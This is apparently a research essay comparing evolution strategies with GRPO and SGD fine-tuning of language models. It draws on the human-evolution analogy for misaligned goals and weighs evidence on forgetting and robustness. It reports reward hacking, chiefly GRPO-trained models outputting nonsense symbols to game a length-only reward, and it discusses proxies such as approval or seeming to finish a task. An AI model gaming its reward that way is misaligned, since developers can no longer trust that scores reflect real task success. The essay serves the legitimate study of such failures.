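The best-supported conclusion from the human case is that selecting a system by one measure can produce a system that pursues something else. One example is enough to show that this is possible, whatever mechanism produced it, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this weak form of the argument. AI researchers no longer need the human example to prove it, because the CoinRun agent showed the same thing under gradient descent, at least in its behaviour. But humans also show that a mind can come to understand the process that selected it without adopting that process's measure as its goal. So an AI won't necessarily correct its own goals once it is clever enough to work out what its developers meant.

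It is much harder to say how likely such a mismatch is in AI, and the human case is weak evidence on that question. It is a single example, and evolution's handicaps made a mismatch likely from the start. Selective breeding is closer to AI training in some ways, because breeders have an aim, watch how each generation behaves and can change their approach. They have produced dogs that are much friendlier to people than wolves are, but they have never worked with animals that understood the breeding programme.

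Direct evidence about AI should also count for more than either comparison. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with war casualties. Knowing that most wars have fewer than a million casualties helps when predicting the next war, but nobody would use that figure to estimate the toll of a war already under way when there are reports from the front. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. But their argument concerns systems far more capable than any that researchers have tested, and Mowshowitz objects that success with today's models can't settle the disputed question of whether the same methods will work on much stronger ones. The human case does involve a large jump in ability, but under a different kind of optimizer.

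The human case is least informative about the form a mismatch would take in an AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became a large one once people could make junk food. An AI with new options could likewise drift far from what its developers intended. But a taste for sugar is a proxy that a small genome can specify and a simple animal can sense. A pretrained language model already has abstract concepts, so its proxies could be abstract too, such as approval or the appearance of having finished a task.

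Hanson's review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) summarizes the book as claiming that we can learn little from training about what a mind will want outside it, just as nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream. How hard that prediction is depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew only about genetic fitness could not have predicted ice cream, but someone who knew that humans have innate rewards for sugar and fat could have made a good guess. AI developers are closer to the second forecaster because they choose the training data and can inspect the rewards, although they don't know exactly what their learned reward functions favour.

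## What differs when the same model is trained with a different optimizer?

The human case differs from AI in the optimizer, the learner and the task. Since 2025, researchers have been able to make a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning one copy of a pretrained language model with ES and another with GRPO, using the same reward. Both methods adjust network weights, so these experiments can't include GP. Both copies also start from the same gradient-based pretraining, so the experiments test only the last stage of training.

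### Rewarding a model for short answers

In one such experiment, reward hacking appeared under GRPO but not under ES. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to answer briefly. They trained it on only two questions, whose shortest correct answers were "8" and "No". The reward was

reward = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

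This formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. When the correct answer is "8", the answer "#" scores just as well, so a model can hack the reward with any symbols of the right length.

The researchers ran each setting four times with different random seeds and tested the models on eight new questions, such as the capital of France. They also measured drift from the original model as a KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. GRPO can subtract β times this drift from the reward to discourage the model from moving far. ES had no such penalty. The reward formula never goes above zero, but the rewards below are rescaled. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

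| Method | Setting | Reward | Drift | Nonsense symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

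With little or no penalty, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols instead of words. Models trained with ES never did, and their rewards varied much less from run to run. At similar rewards (0.919 and 0.911), ES models drifted about half as far as GRPO models.

The averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO models that didn't. This may be why drift doesn't fall steadily as the penalty rises. The sample is also too small to rule out hacking by ES. If ES hacked the reward in a quarter of all runs, eight runs would still show no case about 10% of the time. GRPO reached high rewards only with a high learning rate and a low penalty, the same conditions that led to hacking. At lower learning rates, it stayed close to the original model and gained little.

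On a 2026 conference poster, Qiu and colleagues still listed reward hacking as a weakness of reinforcement learning. Nobody else seems to have repeated the test.

### Do good neighbours explain the difference?

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GRPO explores by sampling an answer one token at a time, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that scores well, whereas ES perturbs the weights once and keeps them fixed for the whole answer. Second, ES favours solutions whose neighbours also score well, and the neighbours of a hacked solution usually don't.

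A short calculation shows when the second explanation could work. If the score f is smooth, the average score over a cloud of perturbations around θ is approximately

J(θ) ≈ f(θ) − (σ²/2) · T(θ)

Here T is the total downward curvature at θ, summed over all directions. ES climbs J, so on average it moves in the direction

∇f(θ) − (σ²/2) · ∇T(θ)

If T is the same everywhere, the second term is zero and ES follows the ordinary gradient, however wide the cloud is. ES favors robust solutions only where the curvature varies and σ is large enough for that variation to affect the update.

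Under the noise-scale theorem in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, ES reduces to the ordinary gradient if σ√d shrinks towards zero as networks grow. As a rough check, σ = 0.001 and the model's 7.6 billion parameters give a σ√d of about 87, far outside the range in which the theorem guarantees an ordinary gradient. The neighbour explanation therefore remains possible.

However, it doesn't confirm the explanation, because the theorem describes a series of ever larger networks whose weight vectors stay below some fixed length, and this is a single model at a single noise level. Whether 87 is a long way also depends on the model. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the weight vector has a length of about 1,700, and the perturbation is 5% of that.

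Dailey and colleagues provide more direct evidence, although they weren't testing this explanation. They trained the same model with the same noise on Sudoku and Countdown puzzles, saved copies during training, and perturbed each copy 300 times at several noise levels. Before training, the average score barely changed as the perturbations grew. After 100 steps, larger perturbations clearly lowered it. After 500 steps on Sudoku, the perturbed models scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed one.

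Curvature therefore does matter at this distance. But before ES training, models with nearby weights scored about as well as the model itself, and afterwards they scored much worse, which is the opposite of what the simplest version of the explanation predicts. Part of the change may be because the untrained model had less skill to lose. ES may still have reached a more robust point than GRPO would have, but the experiment had no GRPO model for comparison.

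When Dailey and colleagues narrowed the cloud by cutting the noise to 0.0001 or 0.00025, more of the perturbed models beat their parent, yet training made much less progress. Tiny changes to the weights make the number of correct answers jump erratically, and with small perturbations this jitter hides the real differences between models. The noise must be large enough for those differences to exceed the jitter, but small enough that curvature doesn't obscure them. ES may therefore need a wide cloud even on tasks where robustness has no value.

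The best evidence that ES finds robust networks comes from an older paper, *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2018). Lehman, Chen and colleagues trained networks to make a simulated humanoid walk, then added random noise to the weights. Networks trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning lost significantly more of their skill than networks trained by ES. The language-model experiments lack this comparison. But ES adds the same kind of noise to the weights during training, so the result doesn't show how ES networks would cope with an unfamiliar situation.

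The neighbour explanation would be easy to test. Researchers could add the same noise to the GRPO models that produced nonsense and those that didn't, then compare how far their rewards fall. If the nonsense models lost more reward, a preference for good neighbours could explain why ES avoided nonsense. But they might lose less, because a simple habit of printing one symbol could persist under noise that disrupts arithmetic.

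### Does ES damage other skills?

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that ES did not preserve a model's other abilities, although low drift on a brief-answer task had suggested it would. They compared Qiu and colleagues' version of ES with GRPO on Countdown and three mathematics tests, using two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

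In seven of the eight comparisons, the two methods scored within about four percentage points of each other, usually with GRPO ahead. The exception was Countdown on Llama-3.2-1B, where ES reached 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%. Qiu and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning barely improved the same model on this task. The disagreement seems to come largely from how well each group got GRPO to work, so neither result reliably shows which optimizer is better.

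Abdi and colleagues then tested what else had changed in the Qwen model they had trained on Countdown. They used HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Accuracy fell about 10% from its best level under ES but stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 steps, the ES model's weights had moved about 1,000 times as far as the GRPO model's. *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting*, a later conference version, reaches the same conclusion.

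Other groups have since made similar comparisons. Hoy and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Their paper, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, disputes the claim that ES causes forgetting.

| Study | ES weight change compared with GRPO | Other skills under ES | Other skills under GRPO |
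|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | About 1,000 times | HellaSwag down about 10% | Stable |
| Hoy and colleagues | 87 to 107 times | General knowledge −3.7 points, following instructions +2.2 | +0.8 and −1.3 points |
| Ba and colleagues | 41 to 44 times | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |

The ratios differ partly because the GRPO runs differed. Abdi and colleagues penalized drift in GRPO but not in ES. The penalty would have kept GRPO's weight changes small and helped protect old skills. Hoy and colleagues ran GRPO without the penalty and still found that ES damaged general knowledge more than GRPO did.

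Skills learned earlier in the sequence also deteriorated more under ES. Hoy and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, using only one random seed. The model's Countdown accuracy was about 37% after it trained on that task with either method. After it trained on three more tasks, its Countdown accuracy had fallen to 20.3% under ES but risen to 40.3% under GRPO. On the main model, with three seeds, final Countdown accuracy was 64.9% under ES and 70.5% under GRPO, but the ES result varied by almost nine points between seeds.

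### Why ES keeps moving after it has learned the task

Part of the damage may come from a detail of this version of ES. Before it weights the perturbations, it rescales their scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. As Dailey and colleagues show, this makes the length of every step almost exactly

α√(d/N)

whatever the rewards are. A large difference between the best and worst perturbed models and a tiny one produce steps of the same length. The rewards affect only the direction.

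The random walk in the weights therefore continues at the same pace after the model has learned the task. GRPO also rescales rewards, but it does so within the group of answers to one question, and a question gives no training signal once all the answers in its group score the same.

This fits the timing of the forgetting. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy continued to fall. Hoy and colleagues found that training for 300 steps per task instead of 100 improved results on each task but caused clear losses on earlier ones. Stopping sooner, or shrinking α during training, might therefore avoid much of the forgetting.

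Ba and colleagues instead think the model overfitted because Abdi and colleagues trained it on only 200 examples. With a much larger training set, their own models kept most of their other skills. Averaged over five tasks that weren't part of training, ES changed the accuracy of a single answer by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points on three models, and GRPO changed it by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9. GRPO was slightly better each time, but neither method caused a large drop. Both explanations could be true, and these experiments can't separate them because nobody varied the size of the training set while keeping the number of steps fixed.

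Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* that "forgetting" is the wrong word. They report that performance on earlier tasks often recovers as ES training continues, and that reinforcement learning can cause similar losses. Schweighofer works with Qiu and Dailey in the laboratory that developed this use of ES, so the independent results from the other three groups are especially useful. Those results suggest that ES can harm other skills, but that the risk depends heavily on the length of training and the data.

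### Are the solutions really different?

A model's weights can change a lot without the model working in a new way. Hoy and colleagues tested this by mixing the weights of their ES and GRPO models, taking 25%, 50% or 75% from one and the rest from the other. The mixtures should have done badly if the two models solved the tasks in incompatible ways, but they usually did about as well as the originals and sometimes better. This agrees with the random-walk evidence that moving the weights in most directions hardly affects performance on the trained tasks.

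Ba and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by undoing changes. When they reset the 93% of changed weights that had moved least, their 7-billion-parameter model kept most of what it had learned from ES. But ES made its largest changes mainly in normalization and attention, the parts of the network that rescale signals and route information between words, whereas GRPO made its largest changes in the parts that read words in or write them out.

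The two methods also affect how varied a model's answers are. Ba and colleagues asked each model the same question up to 32 times and counted how often at least one answer was right. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, Llama-3.2-3B gave these results after training on mathematics:

| Version | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
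| Original | 26.6% | 47.6% |
| GRPO | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| ES | 29.0% | 48.9% |

GRPO improved accuracy on a single try but made the model less likely to find some solutions that the original could reach. Across three models and six tests, it scored below the original at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 cases. On average, ES improved on the original with both single and multiple tries, though its single-try gains were smaller than GRPO's. Some of these tests have only a few possible answers, so a model can do well in 32 tries by varying its guesses. The HotpotQA result is more convincing because that test requires a written answer.

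*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also finds that ES preserves more varied solutions, and attributes this to the preference for robustness that Lehman, Chen and colleagues described. But the difference could arise without that preference, because GRPO makes high-scoring answers more probable. If the model already favoured those answers, repeated updates gradually make the alternatives rare. The same process could also reinforce a hack once the model finds one. This might help explain the nonsense symbols, but no experiment has measured variety and reward hacking together.

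### Networks that people evolved by choosing pictures

Gradient descent had already built the internal structure that all the language models in these comparisons started from. We need much smaller networks to see whether evolution builds a different structure from scratch. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues studied networks that each draw one picture by calculating a colour for every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site bred new ones from the networks behind them. The researchers then used SGD to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

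The pictures matched, but the networks behaved differently when the researchers changed individual weights. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth without altering the rest of the face. In the SGD network, changing a weight tended to distort several unrelated parts at once. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's structure "fractured" because it stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because it mixes that concept with others.

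If goals worked like the skull's mouth, they would be easier to find and adjust in the evolved networks. But we can't attribute the difference to evolution alone. The visitors chose whatever looked interesting, without aiming for a skull, and the networks grew more complex over many intermediate pictures. SGD had the finished picture as its target from the start. A fairer test would give SGD the same series of intermediate pictures, or give an evolutionary search only the final one. Human choices also provided guidance that neither ES nor ordinary GP receives.

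### Gradient methods differ from one another too

Gradient methods also differ from one another, which the comparison between ES and GRPO can obscure. In an experiment by Pascanu and colleagues, the amount of forgetting differed between Shampoo, SGD and AdamW, so it does not depend only on whether a method uses gradients. They argue that developers should choose an optimizer for the kind of solution it produces as well as for its speed.

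There is less evidence on reward hacking among gradient methods. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied how it spreads when one model learns from many prompts. Under plain SGD, the hacking rate of a model that shared its parameters across prompts rose from 5.1% to 100% over the range of conditions tested, while its accuracy fell from 92.6% to zero. A version with separate parameters for each prompt never hacked more than the model it started from. Sharing parameters went from reducing hacking to increasing it under both SGD and GRPO, but the change required a more extreme condition under GRPO.

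In that experiment, sharing parameters across prompts mattered more than the choice of gradient method. Sharing let a trick learned on one prompt spread to others. ES fine-tuning also uses one set of weights for every prompt, so it has no obvious protection against such spread.

A drift penalty didn't always help either. It pulls a model back towards the original model's mixture of honest and hacked answers, which helps only if further training would make that mixture worse. In one condition where training was already reducing hacking, a strong penalty cancelled the benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. GRPO's penalty in the brief-answer experiment may have worked because the original model rarely answered in nonsense symbols.

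### Measuring a goal instead of a score

These studies measured rewards, accuracy, drift, distances between weights, resistance to noise and the effects of changing single weights, but not internal goals. The nonsense symbols show that some GRPO models exploited a flaw in the reward. They don't show that those models represented short answers as a goal, or that the ES models represented a different one.

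Even as a test of behaviour, the brief-answer experiment leaves the models' apparent goals unclear. All eight test questions had a correct answer of one word or number, such as "Paris" or "84", so a model that aims to answer correctly in as few words as possible can give the same answers as one that aims only to be brief. Asking for the names of the twelve months would distinguish them, because the model that aims to be correct would list all twelve, while the one that aims only to be brief might stop after one.

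Researchers could put such questions to ES and GRPO models that had earned the same reward and drifted equally far, much as others moved the coin in CoinRun. They would need many more than four runs per setting to detect a modest difference. If the two groups gave different answers, researchers could use probes to look for a difference in what the models represent. Without the probes, they couldn't rule out that the optimizers had only strengthened the same habits to different degrees.
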